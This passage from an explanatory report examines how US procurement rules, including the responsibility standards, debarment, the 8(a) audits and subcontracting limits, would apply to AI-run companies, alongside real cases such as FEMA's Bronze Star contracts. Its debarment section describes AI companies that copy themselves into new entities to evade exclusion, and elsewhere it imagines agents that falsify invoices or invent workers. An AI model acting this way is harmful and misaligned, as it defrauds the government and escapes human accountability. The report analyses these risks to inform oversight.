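After GAO's first notice, Oready could hardly claim it didn't know its citations needed checking. The owner of a company is in a similar position once an agency has returned a false invoice to her. David Timm, a partner at Burr & Forman, told Washington Technology that the Venergy case could bring criminal as well as civil penalties if prosecutors proved who falsified the records and that they did so intentionally. Proving this would be difficult in a company where agents prepare every document and nobody keeps their logs.

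The Administrative False Claims Act has made small cases easier to bring by letting agencies pursue false claims of up to $1 million without going to court. The boards of contract appeals can hear these cases for agencies that lack their own administrative law judges, and the civilian board issued its procedures in January 2026, according to Fox Rothschild's *The Civilian Board of Contract Appeals Issues New Rules of Procedure* (2026). The $200,000 captioning contract would fall under the limit, but the agency would still have to show that a person or company knew, or had reason to know, that the claim was false.

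An agency could reduce that difficulty by requiring a named person to state, with each invoice, that they had read it and checked it against the delivered work. An owner who approved invoices without reading them would then be making a false statement herself, even if she believed her agents' invoices were accurate. A company with no owner would need to employ someone to make the statement.

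## Bronze Star LLC and the check on whether a bidder can perform

Before signing a contract, the contracting officer must find the bidder responsible, which includes being able to do the work, even if no one has read the bid closely. In October 2017 the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) twice made that finding for Bronze Star LLC, a company that had existed for about two months, and FEMA received nothing from it.

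### Tarps that never arrived

After Hurricane Maria damaged tens of thousands of homes in Puerto Rico, FEMA needed tarps and plastic sheeting to cover the roofs. The Department of Homeland Security inspector general's audit, *FEMA Should Not Have Awarded Two Contracts to Bronze Star LLC* (2019), reports that on October 5 FEMA gave Bronze Star, a Florida company, a $21.2 million contract for 475,000 tarps, and five days later a $9.2 million contract for 60,000 rolls of sheeting. Bronze Star had formed less than two months before it bid, according to PBS's *FEMA faulted for failed contracts to deliver hurricane aid*. FEMA canceled both contracts on November 6 because neither product had arrived.

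Three days later, FEMA ordered the same number of tarps from Master Group USA, one of the original bidders, for $30.8 million, 45 percent more than Bronze Star's price. This order came 34 days after the first award.

FEMA had looked Bronze Star up in SAM.gov and in two databases of contractors' integrity and past performance. These searches probably found almost nothing, because the company was so young. FEMA did not ask for verifiable evidence that Bronze Star had arranged its supplies, and relied on the company's own judgment that its supplier could deliver. Before placing the replacement order, FEMA asked for three reference letters and two letters of commitment from suppliers.

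The auditors were slightly harsh about the supplier, because the FAR generally makes a bidder responsible for vetting its own subcontractors. But the FAR also lets an officer check a subcontractor directly when the need is urgent, and the officer had to be satisfied that Bronze Star could meet the delivery dates. Bronze Star had no tarps of its own, so it could meet those dates only if its supplier delivered on time.

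The sheeting bid should have failed earlier. FEMA's solicitation allowed only American products, and Bronze Star offered sheeting from "USA and other countries". FEMA's reviewers passed it after applying a trade clause that was not in the solicitation. They also passed another bidder that proposed to deliver in 40 days when the limit was 30. Staff had searched for suppliers on Google because they did not know that SAM.gov has a registry of disaster contractors, which the FAR required them to consult.

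FEMA was under great pressure at the time. Its contract spending from disaster funds rose from $899 million in fiscal year 2016 to $3.9 billion in 2017, according to a DHS OIG audit (2021).

FEMA did not dispute the auditors' findings but rejected their recommendations. It objected to requiring "verifiable" information because nobody can be 100 percent certain a contractor will deliver. That is true, but the auditors had asked for evidence that an official could check, which is a much lower standard. FEMA had already asked for such evidence with the replacement order. FEMA also said it had canceled only four contracts in the 2017 hurricane season, but its own records showed 19 cancellations related to Hurricane Maria alone.

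Global Computers and Networks, another of the failed suppliers, won a $34 million FEMA contract for 500,000 tarps that same October. Government Executive's *FEMA Faulted for Awarding Undeliverable Contracts, Delaying Aid During Hurricane Season* (2018) reports that Senate Democrats found that neither Global Computers nor Bronze Star had relevant experience, and blamed FEMA for buying from the cheapest acceptable bidder. This explanation fits Bronze Star, which charged about $45 a tarp, better than Global Computers, which charged $68. Master Group charged about $65, although the specifications may have differed.

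Nothing in the audit suggests that AI was involved. But Bronze Star was a middleman, and a middleman's bid consists mainly of a price, a supplier's promise and some forms. AI agents could prepare many such bids at once, and FEMA's checks would not have distinguished them from Bronze Star's. Letters of commitment would help only if an official contacted the supplier independently, which Medicare's contractor failed to do in GAO's undercover test.

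### The seven standards

The responsibility rules are in Part 9 of the FAR. The FAR Council posted its rewritten version on August 21, 2025 (*FAR Overhaul New Model Deviation Text*, 2025), and proposed formal changes to Part 9 on September 18, 2026 (Wiley, *FAR Overhaul Rulemaking*, 2026). The codified *Part 9* (2026) is also still in use.

The *FAR Overhaul* keeps seven general standards, and a bidder must meet all of them. The table applies them to the Ohio woman's AI-operated captioning firm when it is new and after two years of good deliveries.

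| Standard | New firm | After two years |
|---|---|---|
| Enough money, or the ability to get it | Needs little; a bank balance or credit line could be enough | Income from past contracts is further evidence |
| Able to meet the schedule, given its other commitments | Plausible, but its agents may have promised the same computing budget to other customers | Delivery dates show whether it keeps its promises |
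| Satisfactory performance record | None, which cannot decide the matter alone | Its best evidence, if the same system still does the work |
| Satisfactory record of integrity and business ethics | None as a company | Good, unless its agents have sent false invoices or statements |
| Organization, experience, controls and technical skills, or the ability to get them | The hardest to show; the officer might ask who checks the captions | Error rates and customers' complaints show whether the checks work |
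| Equipment and facilities, or the ability to get them | A computer and access to an AI model | The same |
| Otherwise qualified and eligible under the law | Registered, not excluded, and truthful about unpaid taxes and felony convictions | The same |

Equipment is an unusual problem for an AI-run company because one supplier may provide both its tools and its workforce. If the firm that runs the model closes the captioning company's account, all the company's agents stop at once. The officer must require evidence that a bidder can obtain the resources it lacks, unless the bidder plans to subcontract the work. Under the FAR text that applied to Bronze Star, this normally meant a commitment or explicit arrangement in force by the time of award. The overhauled text requires only "evidence". A service agreement with the model's provider would be good evidence under either text, and an arrangement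 with a second provider would be better.

The overhaul also removed a warning that buying on price alone "can be false economy" if the supplier then delivers late or not at all, as Crowell & Moring's *FAR Part 9 Crosswalk* shows. Officers must still reject a bidder that does not clearly appear responsible, so the legal test has not changed. But the warning fit Bronze Star's tarp contract, and it would also apply to AI-run companies, whose low labor costs may let them underbid everyone else.

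After two years of good work, the captioning firm might still have no formal performance ratings, because agencies normally write them only for contracts above the simplified acquisition threshold and the firm may have had only a few $200,000 contracts. The officer would then have to phone its customers. The officer must also confirm that the bidder meets the standards now, so if the Ohio woman had just switched to a cheaper model, a new sample of captions would be more useful than the old ones.

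### Bidders with no record

FEMA could not have rejected Bronze Star just for being new, but the same rule also requires an officer to have some other evidence before approving a new bidder. For Bronze Star, a call to its supplier could have provided that evidence. For captions, it could come from a test video with poor sound and several speakers, which would cost almost nothing to arrange.

The officer may consult suppliers, customers, banks and other agencies, but under the overhaul, officers are only asked to "consider" these sources. A new company will usually have a blank record in the government's integrity and performance database. But the database lists a company's immediate owner and any predecessor that held a federal contract or grant in the last three years, so it can link a new company to an old one if the connection is on record.

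If the papers are not enough, the government can send specialists to examine the firm in a preaward survey. The codified FAR normally requires one when the officer lacks the information to decide. It discourages surveys for commercial products and for fixed-price contracts below the simplified acquisition threshold, unless the circumstances justify the cost, so the captioning contract would be unlikely to get one. An old edition of *Part 9* has a section on these surveys, but the overhaul leaves it blank. Officers can still investigate a bidder, but the text no longer specifies when a survey is normal.

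A traditional survey would suit Bronze Star better than the captioning firm, because a visitor can check whether a tarp supplier has tarps. A visitor to the Ohio woman's house would find a laptop, and would learn more by watching her agents caption an unfamiliar video, reading their error logs and asking what she does when the model is unavailable.

The SBA can overrule the officer's decision about a small business by issuing the firm a Certificate of Competency, and the officer must then award it the contract. Under the codified FAR, the SBA normally has 15 business days to act. It invites the firm to apply, may visit its premises, and can review any aspect of the firm's responsibility, including ones the officer did not question.

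This protects small firms from officers who distrust newcomers, but it also makes rejecting a bidder slower than accepting one. If Bronze Star counted as a small business, a referral could have used up about three of the roughly four weeks FEMA allowed for delivering the sheeting. FEMA could probably have avoided the delay by rejecting the sheeting bid for offering foreign products, because failing to meet the solicitation's terms is a separate matter from responsibility.

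An AI-operated company could benefit from the certificate process. The Ohio woman could show the SBA her finances, her agents' work and her ability to supervise them, and the SBA might have more time to review this evidence than a contracting officer would. A fronted company could also apply, although an interview with its supposed owner might hurt its case. An ownerless company would have trouble showing that it was a small business.

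### Whether a contractor needs human staff

None of the seven standards requires a human employee. The fifth comes closest, but it requires only that the company have the necessary organization, experience, controls and skills, or be able to obtain them. Part 9 mentions "personnel information" only as one of the sources an officer may consider. An officer could reasonably doubt that a company with no staff can handle a complaint or correct a serious mistake. But that would be a judgment about the particular company, and a firm that had performed well for two years could answer with examples.

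The obvious place for such a requirement in the codified version of Part 9 is the section on special standards, which officers can write into a solicitation when a purchase needs unusual expertise or facilities. The overhaul leaves this section blank as well. Agencies can probably still require a named supervisor in a particular contract, just as the Bureau of Indian Education asked bidders to name their therapists, but the general rules no longer prompt them to consider it.

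For captions, requiring every bidder to have staff would do little good. It would exclude the Ohio woman if she had no employees, while the hidden controller of a fronted company could comply by hiring a clerk. An agency has better reason to require someone who has the authority to stop the agents and knows enough to explain their mistakes, and the Ohio woman could do both.

### Excluding companies and the people around them

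If a contractor is dishonest or persistently performs badly, an agency's suspending and debarring official can exclude it from new awards across the executive branch. Exclusion is meant to protect the government, and the rules forbid using it as punishment.

A suspension is temporary and requires adequate evidence, which an indictment provides. It must end after 12 months if no legal proceedings have begun, or 18 months if prosecutors ask for an extension. A debarment generally lasts no more than three years and can follow a conviction, a civil judgment or a finding based on the balance of the evidence. The company has 30 days to respond to a proposed debarment and is ineligible for new contracts during that time.

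A company barred from federal contracts is also barred from most federal grants and loans, and vice versa. A rule announced in the Federal Register's *Federal Acquisition Regulation Improving Consistency Between Procurement and Nonprocurement* (2025) brought the two sets of exclusion procedures closer together from January 17, 2025.

Exclusion avoids some of the problems AI causes for fraud law, because an agency can debar a company for a serious history of failing to perform without proving that anyone knew or intended anything. If the captioning firm's agents repeatedly delivered unusable files, it would not matter whether its owner had read them. Some other grounds depend on people, such as a "principal's" knowing failure to disclose credible evidence of fraud or a significant overpayment. Under this rule, a principal is an owner, officer, partner or senior manager, and an ownerless company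 has none.

The official can exclude any "contractor", which means an individual or other legal entity that does or might do business with the government. An AI system is neither an individual nor a legal entity, so an agency can exclude the company that runs on the system and some of the people associated with it, but not the system.

The rules allow an agency to attribute misconduct from a person to a company and from a company to a person:

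- An agency can hold a company responsible for misconduct by an officer, shareholder, employee or other associated individual who was acting for it, or whose conduct it knew about or approved. Accepting the benefits is evidence of approval.
- It can hold an associated individual responsible for the company's misconduct if that person took part, knew about it or had reason to know.
- It can extend an exclusion to affiliates, meaning companies or people under common control, if it names each one and gives it notice and a chance to respond.

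The Ohio woman would be at risk if an agency returned a false invoice to her and she then let her agents send another, because the first would have given her reason to know what they were doing. The man in Nevada would probably be at risk from the start, because he signs papers for a business he has never examined. If the company has no owner, the agency could try to act against the founder as an associated individual, but it would have to show that the founder knew or had reason to know what the agents were doing after he or she left.

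The first rule is awkward to apply to AI agents because it covers the conduct of individuals. An agency would probably treat a false invoice from an agent as the company's own act. California has taken a similar approach to civil claims. Under a law in force since January 2026, a defendant that developed, modified or used an AI cannot argue in its defense that the AI caused the harm on its own (Markovic, 2026, *AI-run companies could copy themselves to dodge the law*).

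The official must also weigh any signs that the company has reformed. Many of the listed factors assume a human workforce, such as whether the company disciplined the individuals responsible, provided ethics training, and has managers who understand how serious the misconduct was. An AI-run company could instead replace its model and rewrite its agents' instructions. That might be more convincing than ethics training, because the official could ask for a test of the new system.

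But a company can also seek a shorter debarment after a "bona fide change in ownership or management", and it might present a new AI model as new management. The official would do better to ask whether a different person is now in charge.

### When the same AI can start again

Excluding a person works partly because it also excludes that person's skills. When the Pentagon debarred Paul Skiscim, an aircraft parts supplier who knew the trade himself, he had to hide behind relatives and invented people to keep selling. In an AI-run company, much of the know-how is in software. Whoever controls the software can give the same agents, instructions and price data to a new company with a different name, taxpayer number and entity ID.

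A search of the exclusion list would miss the new company, as it would have missed Skiscim's relatives. The Treasury's Do Not Pay service would also miss the company when checking it against exclusion records.

Erik Hoel of Bicameral Labs and Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute make a broader version of this argument in a 2026 paper. By Markovic's account, they describe thousands of "machine corporations" registered in the Marshall Islands and doing business in the United States or Europe. When regulators pursue one, the group files court challenges, moves assets to sister companies and creates new companies to hold them. Hoel and Aguirre argue that such a company can break a rule whenever the expected profit exceeds the expected fine, because it faces at worst a fine or dissolution, while a human-run competitor also has to consider prison.

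The idea predates today's agents. *Human Indignity* (2018) describes a "suicidal corporation", which another corporation creates to achieve some goal, legal or illegal. It then ceases to exist, so its creator escapes responsibility.

Both works describe scenarios that could happen, which is not evidence that they have. The threat is also smaller in public contracting than in ordinary commerce, because an agency can decline to buy from a company, whereas a regulator has to find and stop one that is already trading. The software can be copied in minutes, but each new company would have to register afresh, which normally requires the name of a willing and plausible person.

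A company that has done well would also lose the benefit of its record by starting again as a copy. If the captioning firm lost its eligibility after two years, a successor could not use the old firm's ratings without revealing the connection, so it would have to compete as a newcomer. Exclusion should therefore deter an established AI-run company more than one like Bronze Star, which had no record to lose. A minimum capital requirement, such as the one in Delaware's draft law for AI-managed companies, would add to the cost of each new attempt.

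Part 9 already covers people who do this. It counts as a sign of common control that a company was formed after another's exclusion and has the same or similar management, ownership or principal employees. Shared facilities and equipment are another sign. Whether "management" includes an AI agent is untested. Using the same underlying model cannot be enough to show common control, because thousands of unrelated companies may use it. An agency would have a better case if it could show that the same person instructed both sets of agents or received both companies' money. It would still have to send each affiliate its own notice, which could be laborious if there were dozens.

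Hoel and Aguirre want every company to have at least one identifiable human with real control over it. They also propose a national registry that gives each AI agent an ID, like a license plate, linking it to a human supervisor. The registry could help with exclusions, because an agency could look for other companies whose agents had the same supervisor.

The A-corp proposed in *How to Count AIs* (2026) would achieve something similar through its rule on human ownership. The AIs inside an A-corp could change or multiply, but it would stay linked to the same human owner, so an agency could exclude that owner along with the A-corp. The paper is more favorable to AI-run companies than Hoel and Aguirre are, yet both proposals include a human owner or controller.

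Hoel and Aguirre admit that they do not know how to stop people from taking money to act as the accountable human. Exclusion can at least make this harder. If an agency debarred the man in Nevada along with his company, he could not front for another bidder under his own name for up to three years. The hidden controller could copy the agents at once but would have to find someone else to sign for them.

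## The 8(a) pass-through audits of 2025 and 2026

On most contracts, a contractor can lawfully leave the work to another firm, but set-asides limit this. A pass-through contractor wins a set-aside, keeps a fee and leaves nearly all the work to another firm, often one too large to have bid. Since June 2025, the SBA, the Treasury, the Pentagon and GSA have announced audits to look for pass-throughs, mainly in the SBA's 8(a) program for firms with disadvantaged owners. A company with no staff that rents an AI model to do its work could look much like a pass-through.

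### The bribery case and the hidden-camera video

The audits began after a contracting officer at the US Agency for International Development (USAID) and three company executives pleaded guilty in a bribery scheme involving $550 million in contracts, according to Crowell & Moring's *SBA Office of General Counsel Audit of Participants in the 8(a) Program* (2025). On June 27, 2025, SBA administrator Kelly Loeffler ordered an audit of 8(a) awards going back fifteen years, starting with large contracts and those with little competition. The SBA (2025) added that one 8(a) contractor had won a further $800 million in federal contracts after USAID flagged it as lacking "honesty or integrity". The guilty pleas are weak evidence of pass-throughs, because a firm that does all its own work can also pay bribes.

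The best-known pass-through allegation came from a hidden-camera video that the right-wing activist James O'Keefe posted on October 20, 2025. In it, an employee of ATI Government Solutions, a technology contractor in Maryland, said that ATI did about 20 percent of the work on contracts it won and subcontracted the rest, some of it to large companies, according to Kovar (2026), in *Solution Provider Accuses SBA, Administrator Kelly Loeffler, Of 'Brazen Abuse'*. The SBA suspended ATI and three executives the day after the video was posted. It later suspended affiliated companies (seven by the SBA's count, six by ATI's).

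The Treasury ended all its contracts with ATI. Its announcement, *Treasury Orders Department-Wide Investigation into Potential Fraud Across Contracting Programs*, cites "allegations of fraud" involving more than $253 million in awards.

ATI sued the SBA and Loeffler on October 22, 2026. It denies fraud and calls the video heavily edited. It also alleges that the SBA suspended ATI without contacting it first and has cited only three online videos as evidence. According to the lawsuit, four of the affiliates had never bid for a contract. The SBA told Kovar that it does not comment on active litigation.

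A suspension does not require proof of fraud. On October 21, 2026, the SBA extended ATI's suspension by six months beyond the usual 12-month limit. This implies that a prosecutor asked for the extension, although ATI says no prosecutor has contacted it. A year after the video, there was no public finding that ATI had committed fraud.

### Demands for records and their results

The Treasury announced its own audit on November 6, 2025. It covers about $9 billion in contracts and orders that the department awarded through 8(a) and other preference programs. The Treasury said these preferences "may have enabled" large companies to use small ones as pass-throughs.

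On December 5, the SBA (2025) ordered all of the about 4,300 firms in the 8(a) program to hand over three years of records by January 5, 2026. Crowell & Moring list 13 kinds of record, including ledgers, payroll registers, subcontracts, the names of all suppliers, and the names of employees with the contracts each one worked on. The SBA later extended the deadline to January 19, according to Tribal Business News.

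In late January the SBA suspended 1,091 firms for not sending the records. Some had filed a day late or had trouble with the SBA's website, according to the law firm Wiley's *Sweeping 8(a) Audits Raise Enforcement Risks for Contractors* (2026). On March 4 the SBA (2026) began proceedings to terminate 628 of the suspended firms. In February the SBA (2026) had announced proceedings against 154 firms in Washington, D.C., after finding that they exceeded the program's limits on net worth, income or assets.

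The SBA had only started the removal process when the headline of the March announcement described nearly 20 percent of 8(a) contractors as "removed". The two groups total 782 firms, about 18 percent of the program. A firm that loses its place can appeal and finish its existing 8(a) contracts but cannot win new ones, according to Schwabe's *SBA Initiates Termination Proceedings Against 628 Additional 8(a) Firms*.

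The Pentagon, which the administration now calls the Department of War (DoW), ordered a broader review on January 16, 2026. It covers active contracts above $20 million awarded through 8(a) or any other small-business set-aside. According to Crowell & Moring's *DoW's Previously Announced 8(a) Audit Expanded* (2026), officials first had to cancel contracts that were not critical to the military, then check the rest for excessive subcontracting and above-market prices, and report by February 28. Wiley's October review of the audits mentions the Pentagon and Treasury reviews but gives no results for either.

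On October 21, 2026, GSA and the SBA announced that GSA would audit the contracts of 689 firms that the SBA had suspended earlier that year. Those contracts have a combined ceiling of roughly $5.5 billion, which is the most the government could spend under them, not an estimate of payments or losses. According to the SBA, the 628 firms received nearly $850 million in 8(a) contracts in fiscal years 2021 to 2024.

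| Case | Allegation | What has come of it |
|---|---|---|
| USAID contracts | Bribery over $550 million in awards | Guilty pleas by an official and three executives |
| ATI and affiliates | Pass-through fraud | Suspensions and lost contracts; no public finding of fraud |
| 154 firms in Washington, D.C. | Too much wealth or income for the program | The SBA's own review reached this conclusion; firms can appeal a termination |
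| 628 firms | Refusal to hand over records | Termination proceedings over missing records, not proven fraud |
| 689 firms in GSA's audit | Possible false statements, pass-throughs and improper awards | Audit announced in October 2026; no results yet |

Inspectors general have so far mainly received complaints and referrals. Senator Joni Ernst, who chairs the Senate's small business committee, wrote to the SBA's acting inspector general in October 2025 about "Super 8(a)'s", firms that she thinks may be exploiting their right to unlimited awards without competition. The Pentagon told its reviewers to send evidence of improper subcontracting to its inspector general and the SBA, and GSA will refer suspected fraud to its own inspector general and the Justice Department. An inspector general's audit of a random sample of 8(a) contracts would give a much better idea of how common pass-throughs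 are than a count of firms that missed a deadline.

Contractors' lawyers have criticized the audits as too broad and too fast. In *Emerging Minefields in Federal Procurement*, Cozen O'Connor doubts that the SBA can review fifteen years of awards accurately and on time. Crowell & Moring advised firms to treat the SBA's letter as the start of an investigation meant to find grounds for removing them. Both law firms sell advice to worried contractors, but the suspension of contractors that filed a day late suggests that the worry was reasonable.

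The SBA's deadline would be a poor test for an AI-run company, because agents could assemble ledgers and supplier lists quickly and would probably be less likely than a busy owner to miss the date. The contents of the records would be more informative, since an employee list with one name and a large bill from an AI provider would show how the company worked. The SBA also demanded a signed IRS Form 4506, which lets it obtain a firm's tax returns directly from the IRS. This is an improvement on the process in GAO's HUBZone tests, when the SBA accepted tax returns from the applicants.

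### How much of the work a contractor can pass on

The main rule against pass-throughs is the SBA's limit on subcontracting (13 CFR 125.6), and the FAR has a nearly identical clause. The limit applies to all 8(a) contracts, but to ordinary small-business set-asides only above the simplified acquisition threshold. A $200,000 captioning contract would therefore be exempt as an ordinary set-aside but not as an 8(a) award.

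On a service contract, the prime contractor (the firm that holds the contract with the government) can pay at most 50 percent of what it receives to firms that are not "similarly situated". SmallGovCon's *GovCon FAQs* explains that a similarly situated firm has the same program status as the prime contractor and counts as small for the work it takes on. On an 8(a) contract, it must be another 8(a) firm.

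Suppose an 8(a) firm wins a $10 million captioning contract. It can pay up to $5 million to companies outside the program. If it pays $3 million to another 8(a) firm, that money does not count towards the limit. But if the second firm then pays $1 million of it to a large company, that $1 million counts, and the first firm can pay only another $4 million to companies outside the program.

The SBA allows a service contractor to leave some direct costs out of the calculation, including airline travel and cloud computing. The cost must meet two conditions: it is not the principal purpose of the purchase, and small businesses do not provide the service. Suppose $2 million of the captioning contract goes to a large cloud company for storing the videos, and that this cost meets both conditions:

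- **With the exclusion**, the base falls to $8 million and the limit to $4 million. The prime contractor can pay $4 million to other outside firms as well as the $2 million for storage, or $6 million in total.
- **Without the exclusion**, the limit is $5 million. Storage uses up $2 million of it, which leaves $3 million for other outside firms.

This calculation excludes the storage cost from both the base and the payments that count toward the limit. The passage on cloud services is not explicit about this, but the SBA treats the cost of materials the same way in its worked examples. In one, a $3 million contract includes $500,000 of services and $500,000 of materials, and the SBA calculates the limit on the remaining $2 million.

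The SBA added the cloud exclusion in its rule *National Defense Authorization Acts of 2016 and 2017* (2019), which took effect that December. Small firms had been unable to compete for technology contracts in which most of the money went to large cloud providers, according to National Law Review's *More Opportunities On the Horizon for Small Businesses*.

The limit measures how the contract money is divided, not who does the work. Taft's *Changes to the Small Business Administration's Limitations on Subcontracting Rule* explains that until the SBA changed the rule in 2016, a small prime contractor had to perform a set share of the contract's labor, measured by cost, with its own personnel. Under the current rule, a prime contractor could pay a large company $5 million to make all the captions, keep the other $5 million, and still be within the limit.

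Pete Hegseth, who heads the Pentagon, alleged that many 8(a) firms do no work and add a markup of 10 to 50 percent before handing the contract to "a giant consulting firm", according to Perry (2026), in *Understanding the DoW's Review of Certain Sole-Source and Set-Aside Contract Awards*. Such firms would break the limit on subcontracting, since the consulting firm would receive about 91 percent of the money with a 10 percent markup and about 67 percent with a 50 percent markup. But an idle firm that added 100 percent would comply, because the consulting firm would receive only half. The Pentagon was therefore right to check prices as well as subcontracting, since a firm can comply with the limit while giving taxpayers the worst value.

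The ATI employee's remark does not establish a violation either, because it was about work rather than money, and some subcontractors might have been 8(a) firms. ATI would have far exceeded the limit if 80 percent of the money on an 8(a) service contract went to large companies. Payment records for each contract would settle the question, and contracting officers have authority to ask for them.

### Does a rented AI model count as a subcontractor?

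The rule's drafters assumed that a contractor's own people or another firm would do the work. Suppose the company with the $10 million contract has an owner but no employees. It pays a large AI company $1.5 million to use a model that writes the captions, and a large captioning firm $4 million for people to check them. Whether the contractor complies depends on how the rule treats the $1.5 million.

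| Treatment of the AI payment | Base | Limit | Payments that count | Within the limit? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The contractor's own performance | $10 million | $5 million | $4 million | Yes |
| A subcontract | $10 million | $5 million | $5.5 million | No |
| An excluded cloud cost | $8.5 million | $4.25 million | $4 million | Yes |

One argument is that the AI's work counts as the contractor's own performance, just as a photographer who rents a camera still takes the photographs. The AI company provides a general tool, may not know that the contract exists, and has not promised anyone accurate captions. The FAR's wording supports this argument because it limits payments to "subcontractors", and a supplier of general software may not be one.

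The SBA's version of "subcontract" is broader because it covers payments to "firms" that are not similarly situated. The list of excluded costs also suggests that services bought for a contract count unless the rule exempts them. For example, the SBA thought it necessary to exclude airfare, even though an airline does none of the government's work when it flies a contractor to a meeting.

The payment for the AI model may not qualify as an excluded cloud computing cost, even though companies usually rent models through the cloud, because the agency is buying captions and the model writes them. The contractor could argue that the agency's purpose is to get captions, not computing. But Mondaq describes the exclusion as covering cases in which the small business performs other services that are the main purpose of the contract, and this company performs almost none. The payment could also fail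 the other condition, because small businesses rent out AI models.

The wording of the SBA's rule favors counting the payment towards the limit, as if it were a subcontract. Nobody wrote these rules with AI in mind, and the SBA or a court could reasonably read them differently. Under this reading, oddly, the same work would count as the company's own performance if it bought its own computers and ran a freely available model on them, because it would not be paying an outside firm to write the captions.

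For many small contracts the answer would make no difference, because AI is cheap. At the rate in the Bottleneck Labs trial, running the Ohio woman's office with agents would cost about $49,000 a year. If the captions cost another $30,000 to make, she would pay AI companies $79,000, or about 40 percent of a $200,000 contract. That would be within the limit on every reading, even if she had no employees. The test that applied before 2016 would have been much harder for her to meet, because any human labor she bought from another firm would not have counted as her own.

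The SBA also has an ostensible subcontractor rule, which lets it treat a small firm and its subcontractor as affiliated if the subcontractor would perform the "primary and vital" parts of a contract or the small firm relies on it unusually heavily. Affiliation usually makes the small firm too large to qualify. An official might apply the rule to the captioning company, since the model does the most important work. But Crowell & Moring's signs of unusual reliance include hiring most of the workforce and taking managers from the subcontractor, and an AI provider supplies neither workers nor managers. According to SmallGovCon, staying within the limit on subcontracting can also be a defense against some findings under this rule.

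Other warning signs would be missing. Investigators look for a subcontractor's employees who use the prime contractor's email addresses or deal directly with the agency, but an AI agent would properly use the company's own address. The Pentagon also told reviewers to confirm that the main contacts and the people doing the specialized work belong to the prime contractor. This check would be more useful for an AI-run company, which would have to say that it had no such people or name some falsely.

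### Ownership and control by an individual

An ownerless AI company should be found ineligible for the 8(a) program before the subcontracting limit on a contract becomes relevant. With certain exceptions, one or more disadvantaged individuals who are US citizens must own at least 51 percent of an 8(a) firm, and disadvantaged individuals must control its management and daily business. A company with no owner or human manager meets neither requirement.

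It would also have nobody whose disadvantage it could prove. The limits on net worth and income that the SBA applied to the 154 firms concern people's finances, and software has no personal tax return. In June 2026, the SBA proposed to end admission based solely on belonging to a racial minority (Jamison, 2026, *SBA Proposes Rule Ending Race-Based Eligibility for 8(a) Contracting Program*). The final rule, published on August 11, makes the evidence still more personal (Miller, 2026, *SBA Transforms 8(a) Program To Be Race Neutral*). Law360's *New SBA Rule May Send Applicants Back To Square One* calls the resulting standard of evidence largely untested.

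Firms that belong to Indian tribes and certain other Native organizations are an exception and can qualify without an individual owner. ATI, for example, belongs wholly or mainly to the Susanville Indian Rancheria, a tribe in California. Tribal Business News reports that Native entities received $16.1 billion in 8(a) awards in fiscal year 2024, nearly two-thirds of the program's total. The direct owner of an 8(a) firm therefore doesn't always have to be a human being, but it must be an owner that the law recognizes, and a tribe, unlike two LLCs that own each other, has members who are meant to benefit.

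An AI-operated company would have a different problem. Suppose the Ohio woman qualifies as disadvantaged. The SBA's rules let an owner rely on other people's technical skills as long as she has ultimate supervisory control over them, and she could argue that the same should apply to software. But the rules also generally expect the person in charge to manage the firm full-time. She would struggle to show that if she only read a weekly summary, but would have a much better case if she spent her days directing the agents and checking captions.

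The control test would also disqualify the man in Nevada if the SBA discovered the truth. GAO's cases of hidden ownership show that discovery can take many years.

The 8(a) program exists to help a group of people build businesses, so the SBA must check that those people own and run the firm. Ordinary contracts lack these tests because in an open competition the agency wants good captions at a fair price, and it gains from having more bidders. An 8(a)-style test would also exclude many of the agency's largest suppliers, which are public companies with thousands of shareholders and no individual in control.

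An ordinary small-business set-aside falls between the two. The firm must be small and independently owned, but the owner need not belong to a particular group or work there full-time.

Extending the 8(a) test to all contracts would therefore be a bad way to exclude ownerless companies. If the aim is accountability, an agency needs the name of a person who can answer for the company, and that person's wealth and working hours matter little.

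### Treasury's staffing plans and workforce reports

In November 2025 the Treasury told its buyers to require detailed staffing plans and monthly workforce reports for all service contracts, to help detect pass-throughs and contractors that don't perform. These requirements may be its most lasting response.

The Treasury Department's *Contract Solicitation and Post-Award Information Requirements* (2026) estimates that 20,946 bidders will spend an average of 10.4 hours on each submission, including the staffing plan. It estimates that 6,304 contract holders will spend 24 hours per contract on information after award, including the monthly report, or two hours a month if the 24 hours cover a full year. Both estimates also cover other contract information, so the new forms account for only part of the time.

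In April the Treasury gave notice of a database of contractors' workers. According to PolicyRisk's *Treasury Launches Contractor Badge and Gear Tracking System* (2026), the database may include each worker's full legal name, employer, identity card, contract number, job type, work location and hours. These records could be quite useful for exposing a pass-through staffed by people. If a small firm reported 30 workers and the identity card records showed that 28 of them worked for a large consulting company, an official would have good reason to ask for the firm's payment records.

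However, the reports do not measure compliance with the limit on subcontracting, because the limit has been based on payments since 2016 and the reports give numbers of people and hours. A firm could report that most of the workers were its own and still pay more than half the money to a large company with a few expensive specialists.

For AI-run companies, the result would depend mainly on honesty:

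- **AI-operated company.** The Ohio woman would list herself and a few hours a week. The contracting officer would see that software was doing the work, and could ask how she checks it. She might also look like a fraud to an official who expected a full staff.
- **Fronted company.** The man in Nevada could list himself for 40 hours a week. His agents could also add invented workers and keep their hours consistent from month to month. Remote captioners might have no identity cards, so the Treasury might have no record of its own to compare.
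- **Ownerless company.** A truthful report would be empty, unless the company had hired a clerk. The Treasury would probably notice this in the staffing plan, before it awarded the contract.

Even accurate names would not prove who did the work. Minh Vong, the nail salon worker who let a man in China do his software jobs, could have appeared in such a report under his real name, with a real employer and plausible hours.

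The reports would still have some value in a fronted company, because each invented worker would give prosecutors another false statement to use. The Treasury would detect more invented workers if it compared the names with wage records. It could also use the form to ask how much the contractor pays for AI services on the contract and which employee or owner can stop the agents. An official could then check the payments against the provider's invoices and call the person named.

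## Fraud analytics and the disputed $13 billion claim

Comparing a contractor's list of workers with wage records is a simple form of fraud analytics, the use of software to search large sets of records for signs of fraud. GSA, the agency that runs SAM.gov, now uses fraud analytics across the government's contracts. On August 25, 2026, GSA said it had uncovered more than $13 billion in suspected fraud by federal contractors since March. It drew on government-wide contract data, public reporting and enforcement information from inspectors general. GSA was working with the White House Task Force to Eliminate Fraud, which President Trump set up in March under Vice President JD Vance.

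Outsiders cannot check the figure. The news site MeriTalk noted that GSA did not name the contractors, give the number of cases or referrals, or explain how it calculated the total. The announcement gave no examples but linked to a Breitbart News article that did, reportedly with GSA's help. According to Washington Technology's *GSA claims $13 billion in suspected fraud* (2026), the alleged fraud in those examples came to about $117 million, less than 1 percent of the $13 billion. The companies paid about $29 million to settle.

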